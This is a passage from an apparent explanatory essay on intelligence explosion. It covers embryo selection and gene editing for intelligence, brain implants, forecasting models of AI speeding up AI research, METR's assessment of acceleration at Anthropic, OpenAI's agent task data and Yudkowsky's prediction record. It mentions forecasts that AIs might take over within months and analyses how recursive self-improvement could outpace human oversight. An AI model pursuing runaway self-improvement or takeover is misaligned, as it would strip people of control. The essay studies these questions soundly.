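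Herasight's 7.3 points exceed Gusev's limit only because of the correction for noisy tests. If the tests behind the 14 percent figure were equally noisy, the same correction would raise Gusev's limit to nearly 8 points. The maximum of 9 in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* comes from a higher estimate, that common variants explain 33 percent. The dispute is over a few points, and no one involved expects selection among ten embryos to produce a genius.

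### What parents would actually get

All these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but often it fails to survive freezing or to implant, and the parents have to use the second or third best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses with data from two groups of patients. Without losses, selecting from ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would gain about 3 points. With them, the expected gains were 0.39 and 0.68 points. Since the gain is proportional to the score's accuracy, a score that would gain 7.3 points from ten embryos without losses would gain about 1 to 1.7 for the same patients.

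| Basis of the estimate | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, best of ten, perfect prediction | 11.5 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, best of ten, limit for common variants | 9 |
| Herasight (company figures), best of ten | about 7 |
| The Infinitesimal, best of ten, limit for common variants | 6 |
| Karavani and colleagues, best of ten, scores of 2019 | 3 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, real IVF patients, score of 2016 | 0.39 and 0.68 |

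Medical geneticists mostly oppose polygenic embryo screening, even for disease. The European Society of Human Genetics has called it unproven and unethical, and in 2024 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concluded that it was not yet appropriate for clinical use. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes it as still experimental and says most of the data come from models, not from children. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* tested breast cancer scores and advises against routinely using them to choose embryos, partly because nobody has established the long-term effects on a child's health. These objections are stronger for intelligence, because the parents aren't trying to prevent an illness.

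Selecting for a high score may also select for unwanted traits. Herasight looked for links between its score and 20 psychological traits in children, and nearly all the links it found were favourable, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder. But it compared children from different families, and a comfortable home could produce the same pattern. Gusev also describes a result from UK Biobank in which variants associated with higher intelligence in their carriers tend to be associated with lower intelligence in the carriers' children, after accounting for what the children inherit. Nobody has a good explanation. The result matters less for choosing an embryo than it might seem, since sibling comparisons measure the effect on the carrier directly, but it shows that researchers don't fully understand what these scores measure.

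Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, argue that the embryo-screening industry is dangerously underregulated. They quote Stephen Hsu, who co-founded the screening company Genomic Prediction, as saying that people would be interested in a tool that made a child three times as likely to get into MIT. A 7-point gain is enough to triple someone's chance of having an IQ above about 133, because few people are near the top of a normal curve.

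### Selecting again and again

Stem cells would solve the shortage of eggs, because if a laboratory could turn a woman's skin cells into eggs, a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that this would add 15 to 30 points in practice. The upper end looks too high. With 500 embryos, *i*(*n*) is about 3.04, so even perfect prediction would add only 23 points if *s* is 7.5. Herasight's figures imply a gain of about 14.

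Repeating the process is more powerful. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with describing the idea in its present form in 2009. It has four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and choose the ones with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
3. Fertilize the new eggs with the new sperm to make another set of embryos.
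4. Repeat until the changes are as large as desired, and only then start a pregnancy.

If every round gained 11.5 points, as the first would with ten embryos and perfect prediction, ten rounds would add 115 points in about five years. The real total would be lower because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs, and the scores become less reliable as the embryos become less like the people whose DNA researchers used to build the scores. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would also have to start with many donors, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raise them. Crossing the result with the parents' cells would restore the genetic relationship but lose much of the gain.

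Even so, this is the method that persuaded people at MIRI to take genetics seriously. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that the method might be the only form of intelligence augmentation, apart from brain emulation, strong enough to affect how AI development turns out.

Only the second step is missing. Japanese researchers made mouse eggs entirely in the laboratory in 2016, and some of them became healthy pups. Human cells have been much harder to work with. In 2024 a team in Kyoto grew large numbers of the early cells that normally develop into eggs and sperm, but did not bring them to maturity. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs, made the eggs discard half their chromosomes, and fertilized them. About 9 percent grew into early embryos, all with chromosomal abnormalities. The Oregon method also uses up one donated egg for each new one, so it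 wouldn't supply the hundreds that repeated selection needs.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) is the broadest guide to these methods. Benson-Tilsen warns that the figures in its summary table are made up, but the text also contains one reasoned estimate. Benson-Tilsen thinks several methods could raise a genome's score by 10 standard deviations. Public scores already explain more than 12 percent of the variation in IQ, which means a correlation of at least a third. A gain of 10 standard deviations in score would therefore raise intelligence by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points.

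Fifty points would be a very large change, but Benson-Tilsen is aiming for 105 points, or seven standard deviations, which about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. Getting there from average parents with the same score would take 21 standard deviations of selection. Very intelligent donors or a better score would reduce the selection needed.

The main bottleneck Benson-Tilsen identifies is getting the right chemical marks on the DNA, which help determine which genes a cell uses. The body resets these marks when it makes eggs and sperm. A cell that has spent months in a dish may have an excellent genome but the wrong marks, and an embryo made from it may not develop normally. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* treats these marks as a central problem for every strong method, whether it relies on selection or editing.

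### Editing embryos

A laboratory could use a gene editor such as CRISPR to write the desired variants into an embryo, instead of waiting for a good combination to turn up. According to *Embryo Editing*, the gain then doesn't depend on having many embryos to choose from, and if one embryo fails to implant, the next carries the same edits.

As a rough calculation, suppose again that 10,000 variants have equal effects and together account for half of the variation in IQ. Each favourable copy then adds about 0.15 points, so a gain of 50 points needs more than 300 edits. Real variants differ in the size of their effects, and editing the largest first would reduce the number needed. But a polygenic score often relies on a marker that is only near the variant that affects IQ. Editing the marker alone would do nothing, though it works well enough for selection because an embryo nearly always inherits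 the two together. If only one edit in three changed a variant that affects IQ, the same gain would take about 1,000 edits.

Editing therefore has no fixed upper limit in theory, but the practical limit is very low. Every edit risks damaging the DNA somewhere else, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* notes that the technique doesn't yet scale beyond a few distinct changes. Researchers still lack a reliable list of the variants that cause differences in intelligence and a way to change hundreds of them safely in one cell. *How to Make Superbabies*, a roadmap by the founders of a start-up, covers how to overcome these barriers in editing for disease as well as intelligence.

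The only known children from edited embryos are those announced in 2018 by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who tried to make them resistant to HIV and went to prison for the experiment. Many countries prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos. In 2025 new American companies announced plans to research embryo editing, but to prevent disease, not to raise intelligence.

### Editing adult brains

Editing an adult's genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and adults can consent. Gene editors, perhaps carried by harmless viruses, would enter the brain and change the same variants in as many neurons as possible.

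Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for gene editing in adults is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Many genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is forming, so editing them afterwards would probably have little effect. Some neurons would also never receive the edits. The limit is a guess, and nobody has shown that changing common variants in an adult brain raises intelligence.

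The missing step is delivering the editor to the brain's cells. In 2025 American doctors treated a baby with a rare liver disease by correcting a single letter of DNA, using an editor they had designed for that patient. The liver readily takes up particles from the blood, but a barrier keeps most of them out of the brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. Making hundreds of edits in most of the brain would be much harder than making one edit in some liver cells. If someone managed it, though, it would be the only genetic method that could make working scientists smarter, and they could then improve the method.

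### Electrodes and implants

A brain–computer interface records from neurons, or stimulates them, through electrodes. Bostrom thought this route was unlikely to lead to superintelligence, and *SRG 4* summarizes his reasons. Brain surgery is dangerous. It would be hard to move information in and out of the brain better than eyes, ears and hands already do, and the bottleneck is probably inside the brain. One person also couldn't simply download another's knowledge, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

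Benson-Tilsen is sceptical for a related reason, which is that no programmer knows what a computer should calculate to be useful to neurons. The overview's alternative is to wire brain tissue to other brain tissue and let the neurons learn to use the connection. Long-distance wiring makes up about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, so communication between distant regions is presumably worth the large amount of tissue it takes. Adding wires between regions might therefore help a person think. Connecting two people's brains might also help, and could need perhaps a hundredth as many wires.

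There is no serious estimate of how much implants could add. Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect would take more than a million connections. Present implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. The implant that the company Neuralink first put into a volunteer, in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes, about a thousandth of the number Benson-Tilsen thinks is needed.

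In two trials reported in 2023, people who could no longer speak intelligibly produced 62 and 78 words a minute through implants that decoded their attempts at speech. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. The implants partly restored an ability lost to illness, which is not evidence that they could raise a healthy person above normal.

### What the totals mean for an explosion

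For embryo selection, the answer is fairly clear. Suppose that every child gained 7 points. The share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 0.13 percent to 0.57 percent, so there would be four times as many of them. That could matter a good deal for science. But only about one American birth in forty involves IVF, and if those children alone gained 7 points, the number above 145 would go up by about 8 percent. There is also a precedent of a kind. Average scores on IQ tests rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, so whole populations have already gained 7 points in less than 25 years, and no explosion followed. (Researchers dispute how much of that rise was a real increase in ability.)

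The stronger methods are harder to judge. Repeated selection can produce a new generation of cells in six months, but each round of Good's feedback loop still takes twenty years or more, because a child has to grow up and become a researcher, however many rounds of selection came before the pregnancy. A commenter on *SRG 4* also pointed out that even someone far more intelligent than John von Neumann would not have time to become an expert in everything.

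A less obvious problem is that improvements could run out. Selection and most editing would only collect variants that people already carry, and a skilled laboratory could gather a large share of the good ones in the first generation. The children might be brilliant, but they could not produce a similar gain in their own children the same way, because most of the good variants would already be in place. They would have to invent new ones, which would require understanding how a brain works. A large first step is therefore weak evidence that the multiplication factor *k* would be above 1.

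The effects of so many variants might also stop adding up. They add up within the normal range, and for height they do so well beyond it. Karavani and colleagues mention an extraordinarily tall basketball player whose polygenic score was more than four standard deviations above average. Selective breeding can move a trait much further. A meat chicken bred in 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as one of a 1957 breed on the same feed. But fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and thinking probably depends more than weight does on the balance between parts of the body. If many variants each push some property of the brain in the same direction, a few may help, but all of them together may push it too far.

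No one knows what a gain of 105 points would mean, either. An IQ score is a ranking. Test makers give the test to a sample of people and convert each person's rank into a position on a normal curve. Only about eight people alive would be six standard deviations above average, too few for any sample to set the scale there. A score of 205 is seven above, where there is probably nobody, so it can only be an extrapolation. Someone that intelligent might be as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary professor, or might be only slightly better than him at most things.

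### Bostrom's assessment and the evidence since

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected biological enhancement to succeed after enough incremental progress. It might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived, which would arguably count as superintelligence. But he expected machines to overtake even enhanced people eventually. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article for The Conversation, he wrote that the limits of information processing in machines "far exceed those of a biological cortex however far enhanced". Enhancement would also speed up the arrival of such machines, because smarter people would be better computer scientists. He still thought biological enhancement was perhaps the most attractive path, for safety reasons.

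Nothing since then has made biology more likely to get there first. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for simple embryo selection has held up well. Polygenic scores have improved roughly as people hoped, parents can buy the service, and the gains are small. The larger gains still depend on making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. AI has advanced much faster than Bostrom's sources expected. He cited a survey in which researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, and called the figure not "entirely crazy", but stressed that it could happen much sooner or much later. AI agents already carry out some research tasks without help, while a child from an embryo selected today will turn twenty around 2047.

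## Forecasting models and measurements of AI that improves AI

In 2008, Phil Goetz asked Yudkowsky for equations with specific numbers, which nobody had. Forecasters have since built models of AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2026 AI companies began to publish measurements from their own laboratories. Most of the models depend on one quantity that is still very uncertain.

### A gradual takeoff that is still fast

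Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the best-known alternative to Yudkowsky's hard takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the world. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires 19 percent annual growth, about six times the recent rate, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

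Christiano argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than to build the thing itself. He concluded that AI slightly less capable than a superintelligence will come first, and will already be transforming the economy before anyone has a superintelligence. He also replied to Yudkowsky's evidence from human evolution. Natural selection did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, he argued, so a small change could produce a sudden leap in that ability. AI developers try to make every model useful, so they are less likely to miss such an easy gain.

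Christiano originally gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance by this definition, and later 40 to 50 percent. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by November 2026 he thought that AIs might take over within six to twelve months, and he wanted a pause in development. He can believe this and still think that progress is continuous. But the world economy has not come close to growing by 19 percent a year, so if AI overtook people that soon, the takeoff could easily count as fast by his definition.

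The researcher Tom Davidson turned the gradual view into a model based on the growth of computing power. In his original version, as an Astral Codex Ten review describes it, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The review compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

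### When does the loop accelerate?

Davidson's later work concentrates on a narrower loop, in which AI improves the software of AI while the number of chips stays the same. Let *A* be the level of the software, meaning how much it can accomplish with a given amount of computing power, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. A standard equation from the economics of innovation is

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^*a* × *A*^(1−*b*).

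The exponent *a* describes how much extra researchers help. If *a* is 0.6, doubling the labour makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent *b* describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *L*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*), so with *b* above zero the same team makes smaller percentage gains as the software improves.

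While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more or better researchers on the same chips. The simplest assumption is that *L* is proportional to *A*. Choosing units so that the two are equal,

growth rate = *A*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*) = *A*^(*a*−*b*).

If *a* is greater than *b*, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Yudkowsky wrote down this family of growth laws in 2008, with his *e* equal to *a* − *b*. Forecasters usually state the condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *a*/*b*.

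The ratio is useful because it can be estimated from history. If software improved at a steady percentage rate while research labour grew, then *L*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*) stayed constant, which means software doubled *r* times for each doubling of labour. For example, if labour doubled every year and software every eight months, *r* was 1.5.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated *r* at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. It estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would.

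The table shows how much that range matters if *a* is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.87 | 295 years |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 8.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 3.7 years |
| 1.4 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.74 | 1.8 years |

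Values of *r* at opposite ends of the range lead to very different futures, but near the middle it matters surprisingly little whether *r* is above or below 1. With *r* at 0.8, the process never explodes but still produces a thousandfold improvement within a decade.

All of these estimates are shaky, because counting researchers is a crude way to measure research and neither chess nor computer vision is much like building a general AI. *r* would also have to fall eventually as software approached the limits of efficiency.

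### The shortage of chips

The most common objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments require computing power. A million brilliant AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same computers.

One way to include this is a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *C* is the computing power available for research. If *C* stays fixed while *L* grows with the software, progress accelerates only if 0.55*a* > *b*, or *r* > 1.8. An estimate of 1.4 from a period when companies were adding both researchers and chips would then fall below that threshold. Whether a published estimate meets this stricter condition therefore depends on how it accounted for chips.

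Even this formula is fairly optimistic, because it assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of chips. A stronger version of the objection holds that labour and chips barely substitute for each other, so whichever grows more slowly limits progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily one replaces the other, using data from leading AI companies. Labour replaced computing power easily in one version of their calculation, but hardly at all in another that accounted for useful experiments having to grow along with the largest models.

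People who expect acceleration reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they can test ideas on small models, stop failing runs early and notice bugs before losing a week of chip time. Davidson mentions that this might not be enough, because some algorithms may show their value only at a large scale, in which case small experiments would not find them.

*Research acceleration* (2026), the first of two OpenAI posts with that title, describes what happened after the company restricted work on its newest model, Astra, for security reasons in August 2026. The chips allocated to a class of training experiments with such models fell by 59 percent within a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. This is what one would expect if researchers have more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, but it doesn't show how much faster they would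 progress with more chips.

### A doubling of speed at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop of AI improving AI has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

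Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used the findings to reconsider each stage of the loop separately:

1. Better AI provides more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in AI led to a large increase in useful labour.
2. More labour produces more total research effort. Progress roughly doubled without hitting a shortage of chips, which he thinks rules out the strongest form of the objection. A shortage could still slow things down later.
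3. More research effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks this is slightly stronger than he had believed, partly because new training methods made progress easier.

He concluded that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way". Even if it didn't, he expects automation to double or triple the pace of progress.

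The second step assumes that labour sped up while computing power didn't. Tadepalli disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips. With Greenblatt's formula, 1.9 times the labour and 2.2 times the computing power would together double the rate of progress, each accounting for half of the increase. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50 percent. If this is right, the doubling is much weaker evidence about whether extra labour can succeed without extra chips, because Anthropic's researchers had both.

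nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no feedback at all. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to deserve the credit. Anthropic's models made a similar change of pace only in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI also found that three of four measures of capability accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. There was no acceleration on the fourth, a test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

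This is a serious alternative, since it explains the public data with something known to have happened once before. But METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not see, and both explanations could be partly true.

### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has built the most detailed model of the whole process of AI improving AI. Its first major publication, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

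The group's model uses "effective compute", which counts both the computing power used to train an AI and software improvements that use that power more efficiently. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need, meaning an AI so good that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They then simulate growth towards that level as AI speeds up the research.

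Setting the required level is the hard part. The original method extrapolated METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, but no one knew what length of task would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. They track the speedup minus one, so an AI that doesn't help counts as zero. If AI now makes engineers work 1.5 times as fast, this measure is 0.5, and doubling it repeatedly gives speedups of 2, 3, 5 and 9.

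| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for the takeoff, with later medians |
| February 2026 | Takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, if progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
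| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The February figures come from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the pace figure from 65 to about 75 percent. The April change followed faster progress in coding than Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had expected, as they explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The milestones differ, so the rows aren't all comparable. A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

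The forecast of November was a reaction to METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined the doubling in the speed of progress at Anthropic with METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of it, which implies that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). On that estimate, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But the same calculation gives anything from 1.2 to 2.4 over METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speedup, and a doubling gives less than 1.4 if Tadepalli is right about AI's share. The group moved its forecast a long way based on a number that METR considered very uncertain.

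Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the AI Futures approach to a much simpler model with eight parameters. It gave a later date, with 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes* (2026). Kwa published it in February, before most of the evidence that changed the other forecasts.

### Research tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI has published more than anyone else about how its researchers use AI. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI's second post on the subject, estimates that when researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent of them without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

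According to OpenAI's September post, an AI classifier read records of real work, estimated how long a person would have taken, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Using real work avoids the main weakness of artificial tests, but researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They presumably keep the tasks they expect agents to fail, and delegate harder ones as agents improve. The 46 percent figure therefore covers only delegated tasks, not all research, and the true improvement since March could be larger or smaller than a doubling.

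Doubling the success rate on each task makes a bigger difference to long projects. If a project needs five such tasks in a row, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finishing without help rises more than thirtyfold, from about 0.06 percent to 2 percent. Finishing without help would still be rare, which fits the September finding that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

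Agents' success rates also vary widely by type of work. In the November figures, they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Very little of what agents produced between January and August was high-level planning.

These data all concern the first of Davidson's stages. Agents clearly supply more labour than they did, but the data don't measure how much that labour improves the next model. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had considerably more computing power than in 2025.

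### The fall in pretraining loss

Measurements of the models themselves provide a different kind of evidence. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, with zero meaning perfect prediction. To calculate it, one takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, then averages the results.

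In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between) fell by 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second.

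That is surprising, because in the usual scaling laws each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power. Steady growth in computing power should therefore produce a slowdown.

But the earlier line was unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI made most of its progress in that time through later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a collection of posts on LessWrong, argues that this explains the break. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president had described the model that ended this period as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, ordinary human research accumulated, the company fixed the problems it had been having with large training runs, and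 it then had plenty of unused computing power with which to catch up. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

The measurement could also be misleading. The sample of code is small, and partway through the series OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

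Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that had about the same loss but scored 149 on a scale of capability where GPT-4o scored 127. The reverse may now be happening, since ECI and a second capability index, MCI, show no break to match the one in loss. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how much they benefit from being able to write longer answers. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's graph, which was that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

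Comparable data from other companies would help show whether AI is driving the improvement. If it is, loss should fall faster wherever researchers use similar AI systems, whereas gw's explanation applies only to OpenAI. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to research judgement, using eight open-ended problems like those AI companies work on. The AI under test designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline.

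The multiplier measures judgement by how much computing power a researcher needs for experiments. Someone who reaches the expert's result with half as much has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

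If AI can get the same result from less than half the experiments, a shortage of chips limits research less, because the same chips can produce more than twice as many results. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that the final scores kept doubling every 14.6 months, no faster than before.

The two results can be compatible. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 2 points to a score. A researcher who is 2, 4 or 6 points better then has a multiplier of 2, 4 or 8. Modest progress in results can therefore look like explosive progress in efficiency. The feedback loop depends on how much the next AI improves, and the final scores may be a better guide to that than the multipliers. The testers also supplied the problems, which were short.

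Deciding what to work on is a different skill, and AI seems worse at it. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but were far behind people in concrete approaches. This method gives no credit for good ideas that nobody pursued. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing.

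If this weakness persists, people will keep choosing the problems, and the loop will run partly at human speed. It may not persist, since AI also judged experiments badly until recently.

### A survey of researchers, and the case that institutions set the pace

A much larger group gave a much later date than the AI Futures Project. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, if science continued without major disruption.

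The two forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. AI could take over research at one company long before it surpassed people at everything else. The survey's wording also affected the answers. When the same survey asked about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2116. The researchers also answered about three years before METR's report on Anthropic, and many may have changed their minds since. Still, the forecasts conflict, because someone who expects superintelligence soon after 2027 must also expect machines to be better than people at every task soon.

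In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that even if AI capabilities keep improving quickly, their full effect will come more slowly, because people and organizations first have to change how they work. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

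The argument about organizations is strong for hospitals, courts and schools. It is weaker for an AI company, which sets its own rules, has staff eager to use the newest tools and can change its methods within weeks. The gap between checkable and open-ended work matters more to the loop of AI improving AI, and the results on choosing problems support the existence of that gap.

### The 2008 picture and the facts

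Most AI progress since 2008 came from training. Companies built larger neural networks, trained them with more data and computing power, and then trained them on reasoning and programming problems. Thousands of people at competing companies contributed. Hanson had predicted that information would leak between competitors and keep any one from getting far ahead, and nostalgebraist's comparison fits this prediction fairly well. OpenAI's advantage from reasoning models lasted about a year before Anthropic's models began improving at a similar rate.

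Yudkowsky imagined a seed AI that would rewrite its own design. No known AI has improved itself much by editing its own trained network. Today's systems write code and run experiments that help their developers train a successor, and gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. That is much shorter than a human generation but much longer than the hours or days a hard takeoff might take. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to scale up.

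Yudkowsky's idea that AI would eventually do the work of improving AI has held up much better. Hanson asked why AIs should gain more from past successes than a team with good tools does. At least part of the answer is that agents can now take over whole tasks from researchers, which Engelbart's tools never could.

It is too early to say whether one project could get further and further ahead of its rivals. If a company's research ran twice as fast as a rival's, its lead would grow from six months' worth of progress to eighteen in a year, unless the rival learned from it. Companies are trying to prevent rivals from learning from their work. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

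No one can yet tell a single large speedup from the start of a self-sustaining one. After a single speedup, progress would continue along a new, steeper line, whereas with *r* above 1, the line would keep getting steeper even if the company stopped adding chips. METR's two straight lines fit the loss data, but the second covers less than a year, and companies do not intend to test the difference by holding their supply of chips constant.

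## How Yudkowsky's dated predictions have turned out

Yudkowsky has been making predictions about AI for thirty years, and some of them can now be judged right or wrong. Several of the predictions in the table come from *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critical review of his record by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher.

| Year | What he or his institute predicted | What happened |
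|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology "no later than 2010", and nanotechnological war before 2015 | Neither |
| 1999 | 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to become superintelligent | It didn't |
| 2001 | The institute's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The institute never built one |
| 2001 | Flare, a new programming language, would solve problems that no other language realistically could | Nobody finished it |
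| 2005 | With his new theory, a few brilliant people might be enough to build AI | Large companies built today's AI by other methods |
| 2008 | A desktop computer of the time could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's | Nobody has done it, and the best models need far more hardware |
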